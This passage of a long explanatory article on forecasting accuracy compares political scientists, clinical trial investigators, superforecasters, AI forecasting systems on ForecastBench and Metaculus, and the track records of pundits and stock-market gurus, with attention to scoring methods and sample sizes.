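The scholars' probabilities were too high, but they ranked the events well. Only one of the 40 events to which the median scholar gave less than a 50% chance happened, while 13 of the 16 given more than a 75% chance did. When Little corrected the individual forecasts for past pessimism, their score improved to 0.14. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts alone improved it only to 0.17, and doing both improved it to 0.10. He appears to have fitted the correction to the same 69 events, so it would probably help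 less on new ones.

Specialists in American politics made the best predictions, although they too overstated the risks by almost 20 percentage points. People from outside political science, or from its smaller subfields, barely beat 50%. Scholars who rated American democracy lowest were the most pessimistic and among the least accurate. The survey included too few neutral or positive events to show whether the scholars were pessimistic or just overestimated change of every kind, as many of Tetlock's experts did.

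In July 2026 Bright Line Watch asked 568 political scientists six questions that forecasters on Metaculus were also answering. *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) compares the Metaculus estimates with the scholars' median forecasts, corrected for past pessimism. The estimates were close on whether at least two losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede after the midterm elections, at 14% for the scholars and 17% for Metaculus. They differed most on whether the president or another official would direct law enforcement not to enforce a court order in 2027 or 2028. Metaculus forecasters gave this a 45% chance, while the scholars' corrected estimate and those of three AI systems were between 11% and 24%.

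The comparison does not show who forecasts better, because none of its six questions had been settled when it was published. Even after they are settled, six questions will be too few to tell. If the scholars do prove more accurate, the statistical correction applied to their answers will be part of the reason.

### Knowing a subject and putting a number on it

Doctors who run clinical trials are the clearest example of people who understand a subject but still give bad probabilities. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* compares lead researchers' predictions about their own trials with the results. On average, they gave a trial a 60% chance of achieving its main goal, and 43% of trials did. They gave a 72% chance of finishing on time, and 13% did.

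The investigators could tell promising trials from unpromising ones fairly well. When a trial that achieved its main goal was paired at random with one that failed, they had given the successful trial the higher probability 77% of the time. Yet their Brier score for these forecasts was 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale, no better than saying 50% every time. On finishing dates they scored 0.52, while someone who knew only how often trials finish on time would have scored 0.14. In Foster and Hart's terms, they sorted the trials into groups reasonably well but gave the groups inaccurate probabilities. Hope probably explains some of the error, because a researcher who expected a trial to fail would have had little reason to start it.

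Like the political scientists, the investigators needed a base rate more than further knowledge of their field. Proven forecasters tend to start with a base rate, and they have practice in expressing doubt as a number. That practice may explain why superforecasters did better than academics at giving ranges for the effects of development programmes, a result that *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) mentions.

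However, forecasters without specialist knowledge can miss facts that matter. One Metaculus question asked whether a senior US military leader would join an election campaign within a short time of active duty. Nancy Lacore, a former chief of the Navy Reserve, did so when she filed to run for Congress in January 2026, but Bright Line Watch found that forecasters were still giving this a 7% chance months later. Specialist knowledge probably helps most when the relevant facts are hard to find, or on regular but technical processes such as nuclear proliferation.

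### Selection, effort and averaging

Most of these contests are unfair to specialists because they compare the best of one group with the average of another. Superforecasters earned their title by finishing ahead of thousands of others, whereas researchers usually choose specialists by their job. A fairer test would score a few hundred specialists for a season and then compare only the most accurate with superforecasters. Leech and Yagudin suggest that specialists with basic training who were willing to forecast regularly might match the best forecasters, though they put the chance of this at only about one in three.

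The two groups' effort differed just as much. The British specialists answered a short survey once and had little reason to work hard at it, while superforecasters in the Good Judgment Project repeatedly revisited their forecasts. Regardless of how much each knows about viruses, someone who predicts a year's deaths in April will usually be less accurate than someone who can revise the estimate until December.

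Comparing one group's combined forecast with another group's individual forecasts can make the first group look more accurate when the two are equally good. In the 2022 tournament, taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the largest difference between groups. Comparing a crowd of superforecasters with individual specialists would therefore have shown a large advantage for superforecasters, and the opposite comparison would have favored specialists. Leech and Yagudin found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of specialists, an unpublished extension of research by Sell and colleagues, in which the forecasters did about 3% better.

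## AI systems compared with the best human forecasters

Researchers also put forecasting questions to AI systems, which have no career in any field and can put equal effort into researching each of hundreds of questions. By the summer of 2026, the best systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on tournament questions. Most of the evidence comes from contests in which people and AI systems answered the same questions at the same time, and from a benchmark whose human forecasts date from 2024.

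### How the systems work

Developers build AI forecasting systems around large language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text and also power chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model's training stops at some date, so developers add software that looks up recent news.

The system that led ForecastBench in July 2026 came from the company Cassi AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the system first turns a question into sub-questions and search queries. For a question about whether a government will fall by December, the sub-questions might be how often such governments fall and whether a confidence vote is due. The system then retrieves articles and filters out old or irrelevant ones. Several models make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning and produces a single probability.

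Metaculus runs simpler bots for comparison. Each gets a summary of the news and the same instructions, which Metaculus has published. Before giving a probability, each bot must write down how much time is left before the question resolves, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario leading to each answer. According to the instructions, good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, much as the Good Judgment Project warned in its course against predicting too much change.

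None of these simple bots finished in the top ten of Metaculus's spring 2026 contest for bots. The winner, GreeneiBot2, ran several kinds of search in parallel and combined the results of several runs. Metaculus doesn't claim that these methods are why it won. But Metaculus's *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey*, conducted after the previous contest, also suggested that the software around the model matters, and concluded that it makes a much larger difference once everyone is using one of the best models.

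### ForecastBench in July 2026

ForecastBench issues 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from sources such as stock prices, economic statistics and records of conflicts. One example, from Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, is whether the Philippines would have more riots in a certain 30-day period than its average over the previous year. The other half are "market questions", taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One was whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of September 2025. The two halves count equally towards the overall score.

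Dataset questions suit AI systems, which can quickly look up the figures and calculate a base rate for each question. Market questions more often concern one-off events, and the Institute considers them in some ways a better test of human-like forecasting skill.

In July 2026 the Institute reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, which means that if the two were equally accurate, luck alone would put the superforecasters at least that far ahead 41% of the time. The p-values for the other companies' were between 0.14 and 0.16. These tests can't prove that the systems are as accurate as the superforecasters, because a real difference might be too small to detect with the questions settled so far. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters,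 which no AI system had done before.

When Harford (2026) looked at the leaderboard in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, superforecasters were barely ahead of the best AI system overall. They scored 68.9 on the Brier Index, compared with 68.8 for the AI system and 62.8 for ordinary people. Always saying 50% scores 50 on this index, and perfect forecasts score 100. The gap between superforecasters and the AI system is less than 0.001 on the 0 to 1 Brier scale.

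The median of a group's forecasts scored 68.9. Harford attributes this score to a typical superforecaster, but a typical superforecaster working alone would probably score lower.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and companies, so it has a commercial interest in their staying ahead of AI, but some of its arguments are good. Its main objection, in *Not So Fast*, is that AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts all date from July 2024. The AI systems and the humans also answered different questions, so their scores can be compared only through a statistical adjustment for difficulty.

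The Institute concedes most of this. In its July announcement, it warned that the comparison "relies on a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable over time", and that the results fit parity better than a win for AI. It planned a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026. Harford's article, posted in October, says the Institute was still gathering human forecasts, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still relied on the July comparison in mid-November. The Institute does not appear to have published results from the new round by the start of December.

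Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. The Institute did not mention this in its July caveats, but it matters because teamwork made people more accurate in the Good Judgment Project's experiments. However, the AI systems also get only one forecast on each market question, and using the superforecasters' median forecast already gives them the benefit of averaging. ForecastBench therefore doesn't test superforecasters at their best, though it gives them more help than a person working alone would have.

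Some of the market questions are also less demanding than the Institute's description suggests. One asked whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which is closer to a dataset question than to the questions Good Judgment's clients ask about unfamiliar political situations. The company says it hasn't found that language models match superforecasters in its client work, but it admits the sample is small.

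Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports another objection, from a superforecaster whom the Institute surveyed about the benchmark. The forecaster pointed out that with new AI entries every two weeks, one of the entries will eventually beat the human score by chance. This is a good reason not to make much of a narrow lead by one system.

### Copying the market price

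On market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market's estimate from about ten days before their forecasts are due, so a system can score well by repeating it. Bastani and colleagues found in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was doing almost exactly this. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market estimates it was given, and 26 of its 122 forecasts were identical to them. Good Judgment complains that the July announcement didn't say whether the newer systems do the same.

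Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out what a forecaster would score by copying. The figures are from August 2026.

| Forecaster or rule | Brier Index, market questions (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own language models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

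Of 527 sets of forecasts, nearly all by AI systems, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, so copying the market would have been more accurate. There was good evidence of beating the market only for Cassi's system and the superforecasters, and that evidence disappears after a correction for the 527 comparisons. Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction, because other people had singled them out beforehand. This argument is more convincing for the superforecasters than for Cassi's system, which the Institute had singled out because of its high score.

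The superforecasters also saw the market prices, and one explained a forecast by writing, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." The complaint about copying therefore applies to them as well as to the AI systems, and a score on these questions mostly measures what a forecaster adds to an estimate that is already good. Dominus also notes that a forecast close to the market price doesn't prove copying, since a system could reach the same number independently.

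Comparing index scores from different months can be misleading. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* gave superforecasters a lead of 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions. By August their score had fallen to 75.6, although nobody had changed a forecast. The index measures forecasters against the market and then adds the market's average error over all questions so far. That average had risen by more than a third, which lowered everyone's score.

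The *Financial Times* tested an AI system on US interest-rate decisions and found it did about as well as the market. Good Judgment, which summarises the test, points out that the system relied heavily on market prices and says its own superforecasters have consistently beaten the market. It gives the example of September 2025, when superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100% and the market put it in the low 90s. The cut happened, but forecasting 100% instead of 92% improves a Brier score by only 0.006 on the 0 to 1 scale, so this one success is very little evidence of better judgment.

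### Contests with fresh human forecasts

Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having ten of its Pro Forecasters answer some of the same questions as the bots during the same season. It hides the Pros' answers so that bots can't copy them. In spring 2026 the bots answered 297 questions, including how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and the Pros answered 99 of these. Metaculus picked the ten best bots using only the questions that the Pros had not answered, so luck on those questions gave a bot no advantage in the comparison. It then combined the forecasts within each team and compared the two teams.

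Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the results of all six comparisons. A negative score means that the Pros were more accurate.

| Season | Bot team's score per question | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
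| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

These are logarithmic scores, not Brier scores. If the Pros gave the right answer to a yes-or-no question an 80% chance, a score of −20 would mean the bots gave it about 66%, while −0.26 would mean 79.8%. With a p-value of 0.935, the summer gap could easily be due to luck. In spring the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either side could have had a modest lead.

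Good Judgment had cited these contests as evidence that the Pros were ahead "by a large margin". They were until mid-2025, but not in either 2026 contest. The Pros did better in the individual rankings, where nine of the ten beat every bot in spring and four did in summer, though these rankings depend more on luck than the team scores do.

The public Metaculus Cup attracts more striking headlines but is a weaker test. In summer 2025, a bot from the company Mantic placed eighth of 549 entrants, the first bot to reach the top ten, according to a press report reposted in the Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025). On 20 August 2026, with that summer's Cup still running, a bot called laertes was first and bots held five of the top ten places. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports these standings but compares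 the Cup to an exhibition match. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company whose system came third in the spring Cup.

One reason for caution is that most entrants answer few of the Cup's questions. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, reports that one of Metaculus's simple bots finished 33rd of 1,130 entrants in spring 2026, which put it in the top 3%. But only 54 entrants had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot ranked 33rd among those 54 too.

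### Where the accuracy comes from

AI forecasts seem to depend heavily on current information. ForecastBench's own language models, which have no access to news, barely beat a constant forecast of 50% on market questions unless they are given the market price. Among the bots in Metaculus's autumn 2025 contest, the number of research services a bot used correlated with its total score at 0.42, although developers who paid for more services may also have worked harder on the rest of their bots.

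De Neufville argues that people often rely on judgment because a full analysis would take too long. An AI system can look up a base rate for almost every part of a question, and he estimates that it does in half an hour what would take him a week. For a question about an Ethiopian election, Preseen's system read official results in Amharic, which few human forecasters could have done without help.

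Averaging also helps if the forecasts are good. In spring 2026, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. But in summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the top ten. Correcting the final probabilities helps further. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a standard statistical correction to bots' forecasts from early 2025 improved their Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016.

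These results strengthen the case that people don't need a career in a subject to forecast it well, but knowledge may still be necessary, because language models have read far more about most subjects than any human generalist and can look up the rest. The systems also depend on people who know the subject, including the reporters and officials whose work they search and the traders whose prices they use.

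The systems' success may not extend to other kinds of questions. Alexander reports that the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them. A conditional question asks, for example, how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. He also says top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it solved one in September.

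### Revising forecasts when news arrives

Accurate human forecasters revised their forecasts more often than less accurate ones, but there is less evidence about how AI systems revise. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, matched 203 Metaculus questions with news items to make 1,613 pairs. They asked language models for a forecast with and without each news item, then compared the difference with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast. The models' revisions were often inconsistent or too small.

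The models in this study were much smaller than those in the leading forecasting systems, so the best systems may revise their forecasts better. The Metaculus crowd is also an imperfect standard. Good Judgment Project forecasters moved their estimates about 20% too much on average, and if the Metaculus crowd also overreacts, a model that revised by the right amount would look too cautious.

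## Scorecards of public commentators

Unlike entrants in forecasting tournaments, newspaper columnists and television panellists rarely give probabilities. Anyone who wants to score them has to search their columns and broadcasts for predictions and decide what each one meant. The best-known attempts covered US politicians and journalists around the 2008 election, the panellists on a weekly talk show, and stock-market forecasters. Average accuracy was close to 50% in all three. These studies are much less useful for telling good commentators from bad ones, because most commentators made too few predictions and each predicted different things.

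### The Hamilton College study

*Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?* (2011), by Donaldson, Doubleday and three fellow students at Hamilton College in New York State, scored predictions made between September 2007 and December 2008. The students listed 22 widely read columnists and 36 people who had appeared at least five times on the main Sunday political talk shows. They drew 25 names at random and then, according to Hamilton College's summary, added the columnist George Will because he was so prominent. The final 26 were 14 journalists and 12 politicians, officials and campaign staff, so almost half were not pundits in the usual sense.

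The students read up to 20 columns or television transcripts for most of the people they studied. They rated the wording of each prediction from 1 (will not happen) to 5 (will happen), with 3 for a hedge, and then checked the outcome. Two students coded each person's predictions independently and settled differences by discussion. They dropped "if" predictions whose condition never came true.

A person gained a point for each prediction that leaned the right way, lost a point for each that leaned the wrong way and got nothing for a hedge. The students divided the total by the number of predictions and multiplied by ten. Paul Krugman of the *New York Times*, for example, got 15 predictions right, got one wrong and hedged one, so he scored 10 × (15 − 1)/17, or 8.2, the highest score.

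| Person | Right | Wrong | Hedged | Score (−10 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Krugman | 15 | 1 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Kathleen Parker | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6.7 |
| Nancy Pelosi | 20 | 3 | 4 | 6.3 |
| David Brooks | 13 | 2 | 4 | 5.8 |
| George Will | 18 | 14 | 16 | 0.8 |
| Sam Donaldson | 7 | 9 | 9 | −0.8 |
| Lindsey Graham | 13 | 27 | 1 | −3.4 |
| Cal Thomas | 1 | 14 | 0 | −8.7 |

Of these people's predictions that took a side, 64% were right, although the college's press release, *Pundits as Accurate as Coin Toss According to Study*, said readers could match most of them by flipping a coin. The college's summary gives a total of 472 predictions, but the individual results in the paper add up to 436, of which 229 were right, 130 wrong and 77 hedged. The share that were right falls to 53% only if hedges count as misses, which is how the students ran their coin-flip test. This was unfair to anyone who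 sometimes hedged, because a coin always takes a side.

By the students' test, six people did significantly better than a coin, four did significantly worse, and the other 16 did neither. George Will was one of the four, although he was right more often than he was wrong. Another was Sam Donaldson of ABC, who had seven hits and nine misses, a result a coin could easily produce. The students also calculated the chance of getting exactly the observed number right, whereas the usual test calculates the chance of a result at least that extreme. Their method makes more results look significant, although they believed it was more cautious. Without the hedges, and with the usual two-sided test, seven people did significantly better than a coin and two, Graham and Thomas, did significantly worse.

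Liberals were more accurate than conservatives in this sample, and people with law degrees were less accurate than people without them. Neither result is strong evidence, because the students tested nine characteristics on 26 people, only eight of whom had law degrees, and 2008 was a very good year for Democrats. Ed Rendell, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, talked almost entirely about the coming elections and scored 7.0. Lindsey Graham, a Republican senator and close friend of John McCain, kept predicting that McCain would win the presidency and various swing states. If McCain had won, Graham would have scored much better and Rendell much worse, though neither man's judgement would have been different. The liberal advantage remained when the students removed predictions about the November election, but the other predictions came from the same 16 months, and the students themselves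 doubted that the result would hold in other periods.

### How many predictions a ranking needs

The 26 people made 472 predictions, or about 18 each on average. Someone who guessed by flipping a coin would be right half the time on average, but over 18 predictions the standard error of that hit rate is √(0.25/18), or about 12 percentage points. Two standard errors either side of 50% give a range from about 26% to 74%, so a commentator with 5 hits and one with 13 could both be guessing.

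A good commentator would be hard to spot in a sample this small. Someone who is right 60% of the time in the long run would need at least 14 hits out of 18 to pass the usual test, and would have only a 9% chance of getting them. To have an 80% chance of telling this person from a coin-flipper, a researcher needs about 194 predictions:

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √0.24) / 0.1]² ≈ 194.

Here 1.96 is the threshold for significance at the 5% level, 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance of detection, and 0.1 is the gap between 60% and 50%. The number of predictions needed is about 47 for someone who is right 70% of the time and about 780 for someone who is right 55% of the time. Comparing two commentators is harder because luck affects both records. Telling one who is right 60% of the time from one who is right 50% of the time takes nearly 400 predictions from each.

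Everyone in the Hamilton study made far fewer than 200 predictions. George Will had the most, with 48, and several people had only six. A few results are still too extreme to be luck alone. Someone flipping a coin would get at least 15 out of 17 right only about once in 850 tries, and if all 26 people had been guessing, only about one would be expected to pass or fail the test so clearly.

The ranking of individuals means much less. Krugman's 15 correct predictions out of 17 and Pelosi's 20 out of 27 could easily come from two equally good forecasters. Kathleen Parker, a columnist with four correct predictions and two hedges, ranks above Pelosi because the score doesn't account for the number of predictions behind it.

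These calculations also assume that the predictions are independent, and many were not. Seven of David Brooks's 13 hits came from a single column about financial regulation. Without it, his score would drop from 5.8 to 3.3, and he would fall out of the group the students called "the good". Krugman wrote mainly about the economy as the financial crisis developed, so one correct view of the crisis could have produced many of his hits. If the results of 18 predictions have an average pairwise correlation of 0.2, they contain only as much information as about four independent predictions (18/(1 + 17 × 0.2)).

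### Nate Silver's count

Nate Silver, who founded the election-forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, checked a much larger sample of 1,000 predictions for his book *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). They came from *The McLaughlin Group*, an American television programme whose four panellists made predictions every week. The Los Angeles Times' *Nate Silver versus the pundits* (2012) reports that exactly half of the predictions were right and that no panellist was better than any other.

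With 1,000 predictions, the margin of error for the whole panel is only about three percentage points. But a 50% hit rate is no better than guessing only if each prediction was an even bet, so nobody can judge the record without knowing how likely each event looked at the time. In a broadcast about Tetlock's book, WNYC Studios played some predictions from the programme. One panellist thought Congress would fail to pass a budget resolution, and another named Andrew Card as the next Treasury secretary. Card didn't get the job, but several people might have, and a panellist who got half of such predictions right would be doing very well.

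The panel's forecasts of the 2008 election are easier to judge. On the weekend before the vote, Barack Obama led the national polls by seven points, but only one of the four panellists picked him to win. Silver told WNYC Studios that another panellist, Monica Crowley, had expected John McCain to win by half a point. A week after that forecast, she implied that the economy had made Obama's victory inevitable.

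### Stock-market gurus

The largest of these scorecards is *Guru Grades* (2026), from CXO Advisory, an investment research company in Virginia. It covers 6,582 forecasts of the US stock market by 68 experts. The company collected them between 2005 and 2012, and the oldest forecast dates from the end of 1998. According to Kiplinger's *Which Market Gurus Get It Right the Most?*, the company's founder, Steve LeCompte, gathered them by himself.

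LeCompte looked for free public archives with about 20 or more forecasts over at least two years, and left out forecasts too vague to grade. A bullish forecast counted as right only if the market did better than usual. If a guru was bullish about the next six months and the S&P 500 rose by 1%, the forecast counted as wrong, because the index normally rises by about 4% in that time. A complex forecast that was right in one part and wrong in another counted as one hit and one miss.

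The average guru was right 47.4% of the time, and eight of the 68 reached 60%. Guessing wouldn't necessarily score 50% under these rules, so the average guru may not have done worse than chance. The S&P 500 rose by only about 16% in total between the end of 1998 and the end of 2012, which made it hard for anyone who was usually bullish to score well.

David Nassar, a writer on day trading, ranked first, with 68% of his forecasts correct. He made only 44 forecasts, and Kiplinger points out that they all came from 18 months of columns. If 68 people each flipped a coin 44 times, at least one would have about an even chance of doing as well. Ken Fisher's 66% over 120 forecasts would be much harder to explain by luck, but CXO warns that one guru's forecasts often overlap. A guru who gives a six-month outlook every week makes 26 forecasts in half a year, mostly about the same stretch of the market.

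CXO has since graded a new set of predictions, made from 2022 onwards, against a better benchmark than a coin flip. By 2 December 2026, 21 gurus had made enough predictions to be graded, and 42% of their 1,222 predictions were right. Saying "stocks will go higher" on the same dates would have been right 62% of the time. Only Ed Yardeni beat that rule, getting 71% of his 51 predictions right. His predictions were 78% bullish, and random guessing with that mix would have been right about 53% of the time. Even if none of the gurus' predictions overlapped, the best of the 21 would beat random guessing with their own mix by this much through luck about one time in ten.

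The "always bullish" rule benefited from a rising market and would do badly in a long slump. Still, anyone could have followed it without studying the market.

Eight people appear in both sets of grades, which gives a rough test of whether accuracy lasts.

| Guru | Right, 1998–2012 | Right, since 2022 | Bullish share since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louis Navellier | 60% of 152 | 46% of 48 | 90% |
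| Bob Doll | 55% of 161 | 41% of 37 | 41% |
| Gary Kaltbaum | 53% of 144 | 42% of 139 | 49% |
| Marc Faber | 45% of 164 | 29% of 52 | 14% |
| Jeremy Grantham | 44% of 40 | 19% of 52 | 0% |
| Linda Schurman | 41% of 57 | 50% of 28 | 36% |
| Steven Jon Kaplan | 32% of 104 | 14% of 44 | 2% |
| Steve Saville | 24% of 35 | 25% of 32 | 13% |

Gurus who ranked higher in the first period tended to rank higher in the second (rank correlation 0.52), but with only eight gurus that could easily be chance. The four who were least often bullish have the four lowest scores since 2022. A guru who was always bearish would have been right only 23% of the time, so these scores mostly measure whether a guru's usual outlook suited the market.

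CXO also uses Claude, an AI language model, to rate each guru's latest prediction from 0 (totally bearish) to 100 (totally bullish). On 2 December the four gurus with the best grades averaged 63, and the 12 with the worst averaged 44. Language models could make larger scorecards practical, since few people would code several hundred predictions per commentator by hand. The models would still have to interpret vague sentences, and information about the outcome might influence their interpretation, as it might a human coder's.

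Another weakness is that a hit count gives every forecast the same weight. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues report that strategists overestimated the S&P 500's level at the end of 2008 by 64%, but a hit count treats that like any other miss. In *Evaluation and Ranking of Market Forecasters* (2017), they regraded CXO's forecasts with weights. According to CXO Advisory's summary, specific forecasts counted twice as much as less specific ones, and forecasts for more than nine months ahead counted four times as much as those for less than a month. Giving specific forecasts more weight is sensible, but doing the same for long-range forecasts is more doubtful, because CXO thinks long-range forecasters have a natural advantage over short-range ones.

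### Deciding what a prediction meant

The Hamilton students treated the columnist Maureen Dowd's prediction that there would be "a huge number of troops in Iraq for a long time" as testable. They marked David Brooks right for predicting that the country would turn to the heads of investment banks, because the Obama administration later appointed many former investment bankers, though a stricter coder might have marked him wrong. Cal Thomas predicted that Bill Clinton would win the Nobel Peace Prize after George W. Bush left office, as a political statement against Bush. The students marked him wrong but noted that many people thought Obama had won the prize as a statement against Bush.

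Predictions on *The McLaughlin Group* are also hard to score. In the WNYC broadcast, one panellist predicted that Ben Bernanke's arrival at the Federal Reserve would lead to a stock market boom in 2006. The S&P 500 rose by about 14% that year. To score the prediction, a coder has to decide whether a 14% rise is a boom and whether Bernanke's arrival caused it.

Words for probability are just as hard to code. The students began with a list of predictive words, added new ones as they found them, and assigned each word the average of their own ratings. This made the coding consistent, but it couldn't show what the speaker had meant, and people disagree widely about how likely phrases such as "fair chance" imply something is.

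Some predictions express hope or support rather than an estimate of what will happen. In 2012 the commentator Dick Morris predicted a landslide for Mitt Romney and insisted that he was relying on the polls. A week after Romney lost, Morris said on Fox News that the campaign had been struggling and that he had felt it was his "duty" to say what he did. A WNYC Studios programme replayed both clips, along with a remark by the editor Bill Kristol that pundits are partly stating what they hope will happen. Tetlock suggested on the programme that they also hope to make it more likely by saying it.

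Scoring such statements is still fair, because viewers hear them as predictions. But a low score may mean that the commentator is campaigning, and it is weak evidence of how accurate the same person would be in a tournament.

### Easy predictions and missing probabilities

Counting correct predictions rewards people who predict the obvious. A columnist for The Washington Times (2022) reviewed his predictions for the year and counted himself mostly right about several, including that the New York Yankees would not win the World Series. Major League Baseball has 30 teams, so someone who knew nothing about the sport could expect such a prediction to be right about 29 times out of 30. The Hamilton students acknowledged that many of their best performers had made easy predictions.

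Silver's most famous result is less impressive than it sounds. The Center for Applied Rationality, an American organisation that teaches reasoning skills, noted in *Was Nate Silver the Most Accurate 2012 Election Pundit?* that he picked the right presidential winner in all 50 states and the District of Columbia. Only Indiana and North Carolina voted for a different party than in 2008, so copying the 2008 map would have got 49 out of 51 right.

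Silver's probabilities are better evidence of his skill than his hit count. On the Friday before that election, he gave Obama an 80.9% chance of winning, while many pundits called the race a toss-up. A hit count treats 80.9% and 51% as the same prediction.

Milder rounding also reduces accuracy, though by less. If a commentator says "likely" for everything between 55% and 80%, and readers take the word to mean about 68%, a well-founded 80% forecast loses (0.80 − 0.68)², or about 0.014, on the 0 to 1 Brier scale. In 2018 Jeffrey Friedman and his colleagues rounded nearly 900,000 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project to match the verbal categories that analysts commonly use, and accuracy consistently got worse. The loss was not confined to extreme probabilities or to questions close to their deadline. Commentators who reject numbers as false precision are therefore probably discarding information,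 at least if they forecast as well as the project's volunteers did.

### Commentators who grade themselves

A few writers avoid the coding problem by making checkable predictions and grading them in public. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the following year. From 2018 to 2025 it made 69, of which 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed. That is 48% right, 57% with half credit for the partial successes, or 67% with full credit, so the result depends a good deal on how generous the graders are.

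Self-graders have to make these decisions about their own work. The political site Electoral-vote.com predicted that at least one US senator would resign in 2022 and leave a replacement to finish the term. Ben Sasse of Nebraska announced his resignation that year but didn't leave until 8 January 2023. The site's writers gave themselves half credit in *Looking Backward*, though a forecasting tournament would probably have marked the prediction wrong. They also rate each prediction for boldness from 1 to 5 and award separate points for it, which is a sensible way to handle easy predictions. They gave this one the lowest rating because senators resign in most years.

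Boldness ratings are a rough substitute for probabilities, which some commentators publish. The blogger Scott Alexander used to post yearly predictions, each with a percentage. He compared his method with the Good Judgment Project's in a Slate Star Codex review of Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*. Journalists at Vox's Future Perfect section also publish predictions with probabilities at the start of a year and check them at the end. Stating probabilities removes any argument about what "likely" meant and lets readers calculate a Brier score or check the writer's calibration.

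One year of such predictions is rarely enough to judge a writer's calibration. If a writer makes 100 predictions, spread evenly over five levels of confidence, only 20 fall at each level. A perfectly calibrated writer would get 14 of the 20 predictions marked 70% right on average, but anything from 10 to 18 would be unremarkable. Several years of predictions measure calibration much better, but they still can't show whether one writer forecasts better than another, because each chooses their own questions.

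### When a spectacular success is a bad sign

Many commentators owe their reputation to one striking prediction that came true. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. Extreme events are rare, so people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them. People who overreact to a few striking signs predict them often, so they are more likely to have predicted one that happens.

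A simple model shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose economic growth averages 2% a year with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and forecasters see an early indicator of growth that is typically off by about one point. Since the indicator's errors are about as large as the variation in growth, the best forecast is halfway between the indicator and the 2% average. A careful forecaster will therefore predict a boom of 4% or more only if the indicator reaches 6%, while an impulsive forecaster who repeats the indicator will do so whenever it reaches 4%.

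When annual growth turns out to be 4%, the impulsive forecaster has a 50% chance of having predicted at least that much, and the careful one about 2%. If there were equal numbers of each type, about 96% of the people who predicted the boom would be impulsive. Yet over many years the impulsive forecaster's average squared error is twice the careful one's.

Denrell and Fang tested the idea in two laboratory experiments and on forecasts by professional economists in the *Wall Street Journal*. People who had correctly predicted extreme results had worse records overall. In NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang warns that "forecaster of the year" awards may go to a series of cranks. In *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, an interview with the *Harvard Business Review*, Denrell (2013) explains that a company that has one lucky year also starts the next with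 an advantage, which makes its original bet look wiser than it was.

A critic on the investment blog Daily Speculations objected that the *Wall Street Journal* data covered only three years, from mid-2002 to mid-2005. The objection is fair, because three years contain few extreme events and the same economists might look different over a longer period. But the argument also has support from Tetlock, who told WNYC that hedgehogs would be over-represented among the experts who made the most far-sighted predictions of the previous 50 years, even though they were less accurate than foxes on average. His example was Winston Churchill, who warned about Nazi Germany as early as 1933. Churchill was just as adamant in opposing self-government for India, and once compared Gandhi to Hitler.

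The market commentator Robert Prechter became famous for turning bearish shortly before the crash of October 1987. In CXO's first set of grades, he ranked last of the 68 gurus, with 21% of his 24 forecasts right. Marc Faber, also known for warning of the 1987 crash, was right 45% of the time in the first set and 29% in the second. Both records start more than a decade after the crash, and Prechter's is short, so neither proves that the 1987 warning was luck. To judge such a warning, an investor would need to know how many other crashes the same person had predicted and how many of those never happened.

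## How audiences respond to confident predictions

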